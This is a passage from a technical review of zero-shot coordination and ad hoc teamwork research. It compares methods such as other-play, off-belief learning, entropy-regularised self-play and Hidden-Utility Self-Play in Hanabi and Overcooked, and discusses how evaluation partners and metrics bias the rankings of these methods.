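Hu and colleagues then tested other-play with the same 20 board game club members who had averaged 9.15 points with a self-play bot. With the other-play bot they averaged 15.75 points, and teams lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% with the self-play bot. Teams kept their points after losing their last life. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each bot, so an unlucky deck affected both bots. The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = 0.004).

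The study was small, and the researchers call its results preliminary. They note that an earlier handwritten bot, designed to play well with people, had averaged around 15 points with human partners. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) says that people still considered rule-based bots better teammates, even though learned agents by then scored slightly higher.

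A later experiment also found that scores predict people's preferences poorly. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with a selection of eight agents, including one trained with other-play. An agent's self-play and cross-play scores predicted people's preferences only weakly to moderately, and even the score that the person and the agent achieved together was a weak predictor.

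### The failed population experiment

Hu and colleagues also trained a population of four agents, which learned at the same time by playing each other in random pairs. This was one of several attempts that did not produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. In hindsight, they find the failure unsurprising because the same approach would also have to fail in the lever game. A population can earn the full point by settling on any of the nine better levers, so it has no incentive to choose the tenth, and a second population may well settle on a different one of the nine.

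The detailed results are less clear-cut than that summary. Agents from two populations averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other, which is more than other-play achieved without card prediction. But these agents were much more alike in design than the twelve in the main experiment, so Hu and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly. Both populations also broke the colour symmetry and used colour hints in very different ways, but they still scored well together because they seldom gave colour hints.

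All four agents kept learning throughout, so the experiment did not test a pool of frozen partners. But freezing the partners would not solve the one-shot lever game, because partners from self-play never pull the tenth lever.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play leaves some arbitrary conventions in place because not all of them break a symmetry. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead restricts what a player may infer from its partner's behaviour. If a partner hints that a card is green, the card is green whoever the partner is, but whether the hint also means that the card is playable depends on the partner's conventions.

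Off-belief learning controls such inferences with a fixed reference policy, p₀. The new policy, p₁, interprets every past action as if p₀ had chosen it, but expects everyone to follow p₁ from now on. The value of action a after history h is

Q(a | h) = Σ_s P(s | h, p₀) V(a, s, p₁)

P(s | h, p₀) is the probability that the game is in state s, including the hidden cards, given h and assuming p₀ made all the earlier moves. V(a, s, p₁) is the expected return from taking action a in that state and following p₁ afterwards. If p₀ acts at random, its choice of hint conveys nothing beyond the facts the hint states. Hu and colleagues call the result a grounded policy.

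They illustrate this with another game about a cat and a dog. Alice sees the animal and Bob has to name it, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light at no cost, pay 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points. Self-play pairs use the light as a private code and earn 10, but with a partner from another run they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 the other half. Off-belief learning leads to a different plan:

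1. Bob treats the light as if Alice had operated it at random. A guess would then earn 0 on average, so he declines and takes 0.5.
2. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal and names it correctly.
3. Alice expects Bob to act this way. Using the light is worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier.

Agents from separate runs all found this plan and earned 5 points with each other. The plan depends on treating the past and the future differently. In a cognitive hierarchy, an older approach, the first trained policy is the best response to a random partner. Alice therefore expects Bob to answer at random even when he can see the animal, so she ends the game.

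Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has only one solution for a given reference policy, p₀. The last player's beliefs depend only on p₀, and those beliefs determine how that player will act. That determines the best action for the player before, and so on back to the start. The argument requires players to take turns. In a one-move game where both players move at once, the method is the same as self-play. Developers can treat simultaneous moves as a sequence in which later players don't see the earlier moves, but the order they choose may affect the policy.

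A fully grounded policy misses useful inferences, so the researchers repeat the process. The level 1 policy becomes the reference for level 2, and so on. A level 2 player assumes its partner acts sensibly and shares useful facts. If the partner avoids a move that looks good, the player infers the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues tested the policies with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot was one of their other-play agents, which had all learned to use number hints to tell a partner to play a card. They trained Colour Bot with extra reward for giving colour hints early in training, and Clone Bot to imitate people's recorded games. The average scores were:

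| Policy | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points without using any conventions. Both the colour and the number are known for more than 60% of the cards it plays. Other-play agents score well with each other because they all rely on number hints. This is still a convention, and they score only 4.05 with a partner that relies on colours.

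Off-belief learning is harder to run than other-play. At each step, a separate network predicts the hidden cards, assuming p₀ made the earlier moves. A simulator plays the next action and the partner's reply from that position, and the policy learns from the result. The simulator must be able to start from any such position, and each new level requires further training. Forkel and colleagues report that one six-level run for two-player Hanabi took more than 240 hours, while one run of the simpler method they propose took a little over 40.

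### Making self-play more random

That simpler method is ordinary self-play with a larger entropy bonus, which rewards random choices. In an earlier comparison, the method nearly closed the gap between Hanabi seeds. Its two-player cross-play score of 24.45 is slightly above the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues achieved with off-belief learning.

They also prove that a large enough entropy bonus makes all runs reach the same policy under idealized conditions. Ordinary self-play resembles climbing a landscape with several equally high peaks, one for each convention, where the random seed determines which peak a run climbs. Entropy has a single peak, at complete randomness, so adding enough of it leaves the landscape with only one peak. The policy at that peak can't favour one of several equivalent conventions, because relabelling it would then give a second peak of the same height.

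The resulting policy may be very random, but it still shows which actions are better. At the end of training, its probabilities satisfy

p(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h) / α)

where α is the size of the bonus and Q(a | h) is the return to expect from action a. Better actions remain more likely, so after training the agent can simply take the most likely action every time.

Forkel and colleagues tried this in the one-move game where players with clashing conventions lose 2 points and a safe third action earns 1. The runs switched from the arbitrary actions to the safe one at an entropy coefficient α between 1.0 and 1.2. In Hanabi, 0.05 was enough, compared with 0.01 for the low-entropy runs. In Overcooked, cross-play sometimes kept improving as α rose to 0.5, whereas the earlier Overcooked studies they know of used at most 0.1.

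The bonus must reward randomness only in the current choice. If future randomness also counts towards the return, players benefit from reaching situations with many harmless options. When only successful coordination leads to such situations, a larger bonus gives players more reason to adopt an arbitrary convention.

The proof assumes exact calculations and a separate set of action probabilities for every possible history, which is impossible in a game as large as Hanabi. An earlier version of the paper also covered training with noisy estimates and ordinary step sizes. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew it, though they still think the result is true. In practice, the size of the bonus needed depends on the network. In Hanabi, networks without memory needed a much larger bonus than networks with memory.

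### When randomness costs too much

Heavy randomness can make a good plan too risky to learn. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which either player can stop for 1 point. If removing the barrier loses 3 points, the best plan without an arbitrary code earns 7, and training finds it. If removing it loses 8, the same plan earns 2, which is still better than stopping, but training doesn't find it. With a small bonus for randomness, the players use the light as a private code. With a bonus large enough to prevent this, Bob answers too unreliably for Alice to risk 8 points, so she stops the game.

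Another of their examples has three actions and rewards players only for choosing the same one. The first two actions earn 3 points each and the third earns 2. Strangers should both choose the third because it is the only one that stands out. Agents trained with a large bonus rank the first two equally and the third last, so strangers average 1.5.

The lever game has the same structure. When both players choose almost at random, pulling one of the nine better levers earns about 1/10 of a point on average, and pulling the tenth earns about 0.9/10. Agents trained with a large entropy bonus therefore rank the tenth lever last, and strangers match only one time in nine. Off-belief learning doesn't help either, because in a one-move game it is the same as self-play. Other-play is the only one of the three methods that trains agents to choose the 0.9 lever, and it works because the developer has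 supplied the symmetries.

None of the three closes the gap in the card game Yokai. Chirra and colleagues list these earlier results for the version with nine cards and perfect memory:

| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| PPO, higher entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Forkel and colleagues found that an even larger entropy bonus closes the gap in Yokai, but only when it is so large that the agents hardly learn to play. Other-play also left gaps of 100 points or more in all six Overcooked V2 kitchens described earlier.

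### Partners who already have conventions

Agents trained from different seeds can share conventions that differ from everyone else's. Chirra and colleagues tested this in two-player Hanabi with partners whose conventions came from people. They used the Will-Hanabi bot, a script that follows the basic level of the H-Group conventions, and bots that Dizdarević and colleagues had trained on human games.

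| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, higher entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, R2D2, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, PPO, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

(R2D2 is another reinforcement learning algorithm. With copies of themselves, the bots trained on human games score 23.80 and the Will-Hanabi bot scores 21.05.)

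Raising the entropy bonus added almost 9 points to the inter-seed cross-play score but did not improve the score with the human-trained bots. The average with these bots fell by 2 points, which may be due to chance because the ordinary PPO score is uncertain by about 1.5. The high-entropy runs all scored about the same with the bots, with an uncertainty of only 0.09. A large bonus makes the runs converge on one policy, but nothing in the training favors the policy that people use.

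The two versions of off-belief learning also show that inter-seed scores can mislead. The PPO version scored slightly higher between seeds but almost 5 points lower with the human-trained bots. The versions differ in both the learning algorithm and the number of levels, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

Off-belief learning also did best among the methods without human data in an earlier test with the human-trained bots. Dizdarević and colleagues report average scores of 21.04 for level 4 off-belief learning, 14.01 for Fictitious Co-Play, 13.91 for other-play and 10.16 for ordinary self-play. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained with a fairly large pool of 144 partners, four checkpoints from each of 36 runs, but scored about the same as other-play. The comparison includes only one Fictitious Co-Play agent. Other-play's median score was 19, far above its average, which suggests that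 many games went well while others ended with all lives lost and a score of zero.

Hu and colleagues took off-belief learning's success with Clone Bot as evidence that methods for zero-shot coordination also help agents work with people. The later results support this for the R2D2 version with human-trained bots, but not for the high-entropy method. Which method scores higher also depends on the partners. When Siu and colleagues paired each agent with a broad collection of other Hanabi programs, other-play with card prediction averaged 16.4 and level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 13.5. Many of those programs came from SAD or closely related methods, which may have favoured other-play.

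All four methods in Chirra and colleagues' table scored below 6 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Policies that a language model wrote after reading the conventions scored up to 20.25 with the same bot, so higher scores are possible. The conventions alone don't explain why off-belief learning did so much better with the human-trained bots, because those bots also learned from games that follow the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues say that their bots take a partner's earlier actions into account and can respond to signs that the partner follows a different convention. A script that interprets each hint by fixed rules may work less well with such a partner.

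The trained policies miss the finesse, for example, in which one hint leads two players to play a card each. Chirra and colleagues counted opportunities for it in three-player games. Policies trained with PPO scored 24.59 when paired with policies from other seeds, but never gave the necessary hint. The Will-Hanabi bot gave it in 56.5% of its opportunities, and in 48% both players then played their cards as intended.

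The original argument for convention-free policies assumed that the partner would also be built to play with strangers, so these failures don't contradict it. H-Group players agree on their conventions before they play, and an agent can't derive those conventions from the rules of Hanabi. It must learn them beforehand or work them out during play. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning doesn't capture the ability to work out conventions during play, although people commonly adapt to a partner and introduce new conventions within a game.

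## How far can the test scores be trusted?

A high inter-seed cross-play score shows that separate runs of a training method produce compatible policies, but it is a poor guide to how well those policies will play with other partners. In the Hanabi tests by Siu and colleagues, when paired with programs made by other methods, level 4 off-belief learning did worse than other-play, although it had the higher inter-seed score (23.9 against 23.0). *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) also notes that methods for zero-shot coordination have had limited success in ad hoc teamwork.

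A low score is a serious warning if the agent may have to play with others trained in the same way. Otherwise it can be misleading. For example, in the ten-round lever game, a player who always copies does badly with another copier but very well with a partner who always pulls the same lever.

Cross-play scores are also less reliable when they come from few training runs. Wolski and colleagues found that scores in Yokai tend to form clusters instead of spreading evenly around the average, so a handful of runs may miss a cluster. In one version of their code, three of the eight runs were clearly weaker than the rest, and 18 of the 28 possible pairings included at least one of the three. The 28 results are not independent because the pairings share runs, so Wolski and colleagues count each run in only one pairing per version when they estimate uncertainty. Their conclusion that implementation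 details hardly matter covers only code that learned to play well, because they discarded 11 of 22 versions for low self-play scores.

### Biases in the choice of test partners

Held-out partners from other sources make a harder test, but the choice of partners influences which method wins. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual options. Self-play agents are easy to produce, but even with new seeds they behave much like the self-play partners in many training pools. Some researchers use the cooperators they are comparing as each other's test partners. A method may then meet partners from its own training, and removing those gives each method a different test. Random players are unfamiliar to most cooperators but have no skill. Scripted partners take a lot of work to write for a complex game, and tests with people are hard to repeat.

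Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, give an example of how overlap between training and test partners can raise a score. They trained some Overcooked agents with 20 imitations of human players, and others with ten imitations and ten handwritten planners. The held-out test partners were the same mixture of imitations and planners. Agents trained with the mixture earned considerably more reward with these partners, but handled unusual situations no better. Knott and colleagues think the higher reward most likely came from the matching mixture. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play did worse when the researchers changed how they generated the test partners.

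Human proxies come from a different source than most training pools, but they make mistakes that people would not. A policy that only imitates recordings has learned what people did in the recorded situations. A small error can take it into a situation that was not recorded, where its next action is less reliable, so errors build up. A person would look at the kitchen and carry on. Dizdarević and colleagues added reinforcement learning to their Hanabi proxies for this reason. The recordings may still leave gaps. The 1,858 two-player games that the team published have an average score of 23.4 and a lowest score of 13, so they contain little evidence of how people play when a game is going very badly.

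### How ZSC-Eval builds a test

Wang and colleagues designed ZSC-Eval to produce varied test partners without human data. It works in three steps.

The first step generates candidates by giving each one a taste for certain events, such as fetching a dish, filling a pot or standing still. A candidate's reward is

r_w = r + Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ

where r is the game's ordinary reward, φⱼ is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that event. With a weight of −20 on taking onions from the dispenser, for example, the candidate learns to leave onions to its partner. At most three events count for each candidate, which limits strange behaviour, and the ordinary reward discourages sabotage. Each candidate trains with a second policy that receives only the ordinary reward. This second policy serves as the candidate's approximate best response. The method drops any pair that cannot deliver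 a soup, which leaves up to 194 candidates.

Many candidates call for the same response, so the second step selects a smaller group whose best responses differ. For each candidate k, the method counts how often its best response causes each event and stores the counts as a vector θₖ. It then looks for the group with the largest

BR-Div = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It is zero if two best responses cause events in the same proportions, and large if the vectors are long and point in very different directions. There are too many possible groups to check, so the algorithm samples groups, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. It also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners. Each kitchen then has 20 or 30 test partners.

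The third step measures how close the cooperator c comes to the best response to each partner p:

BR-Prox(c, p) = J(c, p) / J(BR(p), p)

Best-response proximity compares how well a cooperator does with a partner to how well a policy trained specially for that partner does. A value of 1 means that they do equally well. Wang and colleagues combine the values with an inter-quartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. That makes the result less sensitive to outliers, but it can also remove the partners with whom the cooperator fails. They recommend publishing the range of the middle half as well, but this can leave out the same partners.

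### ZSC-Eval's rankings and the check against people

Wang and colleagues ranked seven methods in nine Overcooked kitchens at three pool sizes, for 27 rankings. Hidden-utility Self-Play, which trains part of its pool with rewards for particular events, came first in 13 of them. Maximum Entropy training came first in eight. Trajectory Diversity and COLE, which keeps adding policies to cover the weaknesses of its current population, came first in two each, and Fictitious Co-Play and E3T came first in one each. Self-play came last in 22.

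Hidden-utility Self-Play won, but it had an advantage because it makes its training partners in much the same way as ZSC-Eval makes its test partners. Wang and colleagues also put E3T at a disadvantage by leaving out the module that predicts the partner's next action.

The methods scored about the same in some kitchens. Even self-play did well in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. A larger pool of training partners made a clear difference only in kitchens with several recipes. Cooperators also fell further short of the best response with the more skilled half of the test partners than with the rest. Raw scores could hide this, since teams with a skilled partner tend to score higher anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training pools have too little variety among skilled partners.

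Another test compared the methods in a Google Research Football scenario where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. Self-play reached a proximity of 0.20 and E3T 0.66. The other five methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with Trajectory Diversity highest. All five beat self-play, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap too heavily to rank them.

To check ZSC-Eval against people, the researchers collected valid data from 145 participants, who each played one game with seven agents in each of two kitchens. They published the rankings for five methods, where 1 is best:

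| Kitchen | Test partners | Hidden-utility | Maximum Entropy | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
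| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation,

r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

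Every ranking puts self-play last, which raises all the correlations. When self-play is left out of the rankings, ZSC-Eval's correlation with the human results is 0.8 in Coordination Ring and 1.0 in Counter Circuit. The correlations are 0.8 and 0.2 for the human proxy, and 0.4 and −0.8 for self-play agents used as test partners. Testing with self-play agents in Counter Circuit would have ranked the other four methods almost backwards. The results favour ZSC-Eval, but they cover only two kitchens, and the human proxy did just as well in one of them.

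### Equal averages with different failures

In PopGen's Overcooked test, some methods had respectable averages even though every cooperator scored nothing with at least one partner. An invented example shows how the choice of summary can change the winner. Cooperators A and B each play with four partners:

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
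| **Best response** | 200 | 200 | 100 | 20 | | |
| **A's return** | 200 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| **B's return** | 140 | 120 | 84 | 16 | 90 | 16 |
| **A's proximity** | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **B's proximity** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

A and B have equal average returns, and A has the better worst return. But both worst returns come from partner 4, with whom no policy can earn more than 20. Dividing each return by the best response's return with the same partner shows that A fails with partner 2. On these scores, B has the better worst case, though A has the better average. An inter-quartile mean would hide A's failure because it drops the highest and lowest of the four scores, leaving A with 1.00 and B with 0.75.

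Subtracting gives a different result from dividing. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, use a regret like GOAT's, but compare the cooperator with the partner's best response instead of the partner's own copy:

CR(c, p) = J(BR(p), p) − J(c, p)

For a fixed group of partners, the cooperator with the highest average return always has the lowest average regret, because the best-response returns do not depend on the cooperator. In the example, A and B both have an average regret of 40. A's highest regret is 160 and B's is 80, so B again has the better worst case. Dividing by the best-response return instead gives a lost point more weight when the partner is weak, which is why A and B then differ on average.

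Which summary to use depends on what the developer knows about the agent's future partners. If all four partners are equally likely and every point counts the same, A and B are equally good. If the developer doesn't know how likely each partner is, B is the safer choice. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) considers both the lowest return and the highest regret as training objectives for such cases.

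Even an ideal cooperator may not reach a proximity of 1 with every partner. In the one-shot lever game, for example, no single policy can be a best response both to a partner who always pulls one lever and to a partner who always pulls another.

The best-response returns are estimates, and they can be too low. In *JaxAHT* (2026), cooperators trained with many partners sometimes did better with a test partner than a policy trained only with that partner. A low estimate makes every cooperator look better with that partner than it should, so *JaxAHT* raised the estimate whenever another policy beat it. *CooT* (2025) lists best-response returns between 0 and 220 for its Overcooked test partners. A return of zero makes the proximity undefined, and we can't tell from it whether the partner is useless or training failed to find a good response.

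### Unit tests for particular situations

Programmers often check software with unit tests, each of which runs one small case with a known right answer. Knott and colleagues applied the idea to Overcooked. They put an agent in a specific situation and checked whether it did the obviously sensible thing within a time limit. The tests cover three kinds of problem:

- unusual states, such as a finished soup left on a counter, which the agent should pick up and deliver
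- awkward partners, such as one who insists on delivering a soup while the agent stands in the way
- partners whom the agent can recognize only from memory, such as one who has stopped moving, so that the agent must take over their work.

Each situation has several versions, because small changes in position can alter what a trained agent does. A hand-coded planner passed 86% of the tests for unusual states, 95% of those for awkward partners and 75% of those that require memory. No trained agent scored above 65% overall.

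Average reward hid some differences between agents. When agents started their training games from positions in recorded human games, they passed more tests. But their average reward with the 20 held-out partners stayed the same if they had trained with imitations of people, and fell if they had trained with planners. Similarly, agents trained with a single planner and agents trained with a single imitation of a person earned nearly identical average rewards, but those trained with the planner coped better with unusual states.

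Knott and colleagues tried testing with people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed very large samples. A small study is also unlikely to include rare situations, which will eventually come up if enough people use an agent.

Unit tests also depend on their designers' judgement, and an agent that passes them all may still fail in a situation nobody thought of. The researchers also left out cases where the right action was debatable. For example, if a partner is empty-handed, fetching an onion or a dish may be equally reasonable. The tests are therefore better at detecting incompetence than clashes between two sensible conventions.

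### What makes a result credible

Test partners should come from sources unrelated to the training pool, and researchers should not use them to tune the agents. *JaxAHT* used separate partners for training, tuning and testing. The test partners included scripts and policies based on human play, but also partners made with CoMeDi and BRDiv, two of the methods being compared. Those partners were new to the cooperators but of a familiar type.

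A fair comparison also requires giving each method the same amount of computing, including what it uses to make the partners. In most of its tasks, *JaxAHT* gave each method 195 million training steps in total. Methods with a separate pool of partners used 165 million of those steps to make the partners and 30 million to train the cooperator. *JaxAHT* also tried up to 140 settings for each method and task. Scores varied widely between settings, so a new method can look better than it is if its rival is poorly tuned.

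Under these conditions, no method did best in every test. Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and ROTATE (which keeps generating partners with whom the cooperator has high regret) did best overall. Fictitious Co-Play and Trajectory Diversity were surprisingly strong, given that researchers had designed later methods to fix their weaknesses. The paper suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing budgets less carefully.

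Results from one game may not hold in another. *JaxAHT* also compared ordinary cooperators with cooperators that learn an explicit model of their partner. The most elaborate of these models helped substantially in Overcooked but made no real difference in Level-Based Foraging and lowered scores in a small version of Hanabi.

A paper should report the score with each test partner and repeat training with several random seeds, both for the cooperators and for any partner pools they train with. *JaxAHT* used five seeds per method. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends publishing the raw results along with the settings and computing requirements. Other researchers can then check whether the ranking of methods changes when they use the worst score instead of the average, or leave out test partners that resemble one method's training pool.

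## Do partners invented in simulation prepare an agent for people?

Simulated partners usually train to maximize the game's reward. They can still differ in their conventions and, if some stopped training early, in skill. People also differ in what they like doing, how fast they react and how long they put up with a clumsy teammate, and training on the game's reward produces none of these differences. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by training with partners that imitated people's recorded games. Such recordings are expensive, so later researchers have tried to invent human-like variety or to get more out of a few recordings.

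### A person who wants to cook tomato soup

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give an example from an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato. A soup needs three onions or three tomatoes, and fetching tomatoes takes many extra steps. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only onion soup, so the cooperator trained with them did too. When a person started a tomato soup, the cooperator added onions to it, which made the soup worthless.

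More self-play runs would probably not have fixed this. A self-play partner that tried tomato soup could earn more by switching to onion soup, but a person may make tomato soup because they dislike onions.

Yu and colleagues therefore give some training partners a hidden preference. Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, trains partners much as ZSC-Eval later did for its tests, except that a partner's reward is only the weighted sum of events, such as picking up a tomato, without the game's ordinary reward. The full procedure is:

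1. Draw many sets of weights at random and train a pair of policies for each.
2. Count how often each pair causes each event, and keep the partners whose counts differ most.
3. Fill the other half of the pool with Maximum Entropy partners, who want only the game's reward.
4. Train the cooperator with this pool of 36 to maximize the game's ordinary reward.

The second step matters because many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. When the researchers kept all the randomly generated partners, the pool grew to 54, but scores with human proxies fell in two of three kitchens.

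Yu and colleagues also prove that every fixed way of playing is an optimal choice under some hidden reward. But a reward that is always zero is enough to satisfy this, because it makes every policy equally good, so the proof doesn't show that random weights will produce the behaviour of real people. The proof also doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner.

In Distant Tomato, the method made a large difference with partners who wanted tomatoes and almost none with people who wanted onions:

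| Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy | Trajectory Diversity | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that only adds tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Script that adds tomatoes and delivers soup | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| People who preferred onions | 343.7 | 325.1 | 334.7 | 340.3 |

Tests with human proxies would not have shown this advantage. When paired with the proxies in three onion-only kitchens, Hidden-Utility Self-Play did slightly better than the best alternative in one and matched it in the other two. Yu and colleagues found that the proxies' games covered only a narrow part of the range of real human play.

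They then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred the Hidden-Utility agent. They then played for the highest score they could get. In the scored games in Distant Tomato, the Hidden-Utility agent correctly added a tomato to a started tomato soup 1.41 times on average, which the other agents never did. It still spoiled soups with wrong additions 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, it used the middle pot, which the other agents tended to ignore, and its teams averaged 383 points, compared with at most 324 for the other agents' teams.

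### Choosing which differences to simulate

Hidden-Utility Self-Play depends on a developer to list the events that partners may care about. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* argues that rewards designed to force diversity reflect the designer's biases and push partners into artificial niches. Its simulated partners all pursue the same goal but have human limitations. Two players land a spacecraft together, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partner sees the game about a tenth of a second late, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds on average to press a key, and then pauses before it can act again. It also fails to notice small changes in speed or tilt. Each of the 45 partners has its own delays and sensitivity.

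Preliminary results suggest that these partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do. Agents trained with them also matched the strongest alternatives in cross-play. The researchers have designed a study with people but not yet run it. Even if the study succeeds, modeling slow reactions and modeling hidden preferences address different problems. A partner with human reflexes may still have a hidden preference, such as never wanting tomato soup.

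*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) considers partners who share a final goal but learned to reach it through different intermediate rewards, such as points for putting an ingredient in a pot. Developers often add these rewards, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent that earns points only for finished orders learns slowly. Powell and colleagues compare such partners to cars from different companies, which all aim to reach a destination but weigh speed and safety differently.

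They used six intermediate rewards, each with a weight from 0 to 10, and chose ten sets of weights. For each set, they trained a Trajectory Diversity pool and a cooperator. In the final agent, the ten cooperators vote on every action. The test partners were self-play agents trained with random, unknown weights. These are the average scores for completed orders in three Overcooked kitchens:

| Agent | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
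|---|---|---|---|
| One Trajectory Diversity cooperator | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Ten voters, identical weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten voters, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voters, weights from a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten voters, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten voters, weights with high predicted scores | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

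The best choice of weights beat ten voters with identical weights by 64% to 119%. But voting alone more than tripled the score in Random3, so the table is weak evidence about Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which had only one cooperator. Spreading the weights evenly worked better than drawing them at random, probably because ten random sets can easily include near-duplicates.

For the last row, a small network chose the weights after learning from 41 earlier training runs to predict which sets would score well. The sets it chose covered only 63% of the possible range, compared with 97% for the evenly spread sets, but did about as well, which complicates the case for diversity. Competent partners seem to have made up for less variety. No people took part, and the test partners differed in the same six rewards as the training partners, so the gains may not carry over to human teammates.

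### Learning a space of partners

Any pool contains a fixed number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that replaces the pool with the kind of generative model that GOAT later searched for difficult partners.

An encoder turns a recorded game τ into the 16 numbers that describe a player, z, and a decoder predicts each of that player's actions from z and the game so far. Training maximizes

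E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, hₜ)] − β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

where aₜ is the player's action at step t and hₜ is the player's experience up to then. The first term rewards accurate predictions. In the second, KL measures how far the encoder's distribution for z, written q, strays from a standard normal distribution, N(0, I), and β sets the penalty for straying. The penalty keeps the summaries close together, so a random z is likely to describe a plausible player, perhaps one who falls between two players in the data.

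The cooperator then trains by reinforcement learning, playing each game with a partner that has a new random z. The recordings can come from simulated partners, people or both. Liang and colleagues used 100,000 games per model when the recordings came from simulated partners.

People supply far fewer games than simulation does, 20 to 50 per kitchen in this study. To use them efficiently, the researchers first train the model on simulated games, then adjust it with the human recordings. They encode those recordings and calculate the average z. During the cooperator's training, they draw new partners from around this average, so most of these partners resemble people.

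### What a few dozen recordings added

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play one-minute games in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter, where teams can cook onion or tomato soup. The average scores were:

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-Strategy: direct | Multi-Strategy: GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
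| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum Entropy and human games | | 91.1 | | 93.1 |

("Direct" means that the cooperator trained with the pool itself or, for human games, with a simple imitation of people.)
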